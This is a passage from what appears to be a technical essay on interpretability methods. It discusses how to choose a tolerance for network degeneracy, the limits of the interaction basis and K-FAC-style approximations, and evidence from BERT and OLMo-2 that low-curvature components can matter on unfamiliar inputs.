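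Real activations rarely satisfy a linear relation exactly, so a researcher has to choose how large an effect to ignore. Suppose the tolerance for the behavioural loss is 0.0001 and an activation is typically about 0.001 in size on the training data. A weight that connects it directly to the output can then change by 10 without the loss exceeding the tolerance. If a new input raises the activation to 1, the same weight change alters the output by 10.

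Bushnaq and colleagues do not specify a tolerance, but suggest that the variation between networks trained from different seeds could guide the choice. This would be risky for the BERT copies, because they would all count as the same network on MNLI despite very different results on HANS.

The experiment by Merullo and colleagues is another reason for caution. Like K-FAC, the interaction basis relies on an approximation that treats activations and gradients as independent. In OLMo-2, components that looked relatively flat under this approximation were needed for arithmetic. An explanation that left them out might describe how the model sets up a word problem but not how it adds the numbers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that such components could contain precise, sophisticated structure as well as memorised patterns.

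A researcher who cares about unfamiliar inputs can include them in the dataset that defines the degeneracy. The behavioural loss needs no labels, so these inputs could even be white noise. But far fewer directions are null on noise, as in the untrained digit classifier, so a description that also had to hold on noise would be more complicated.
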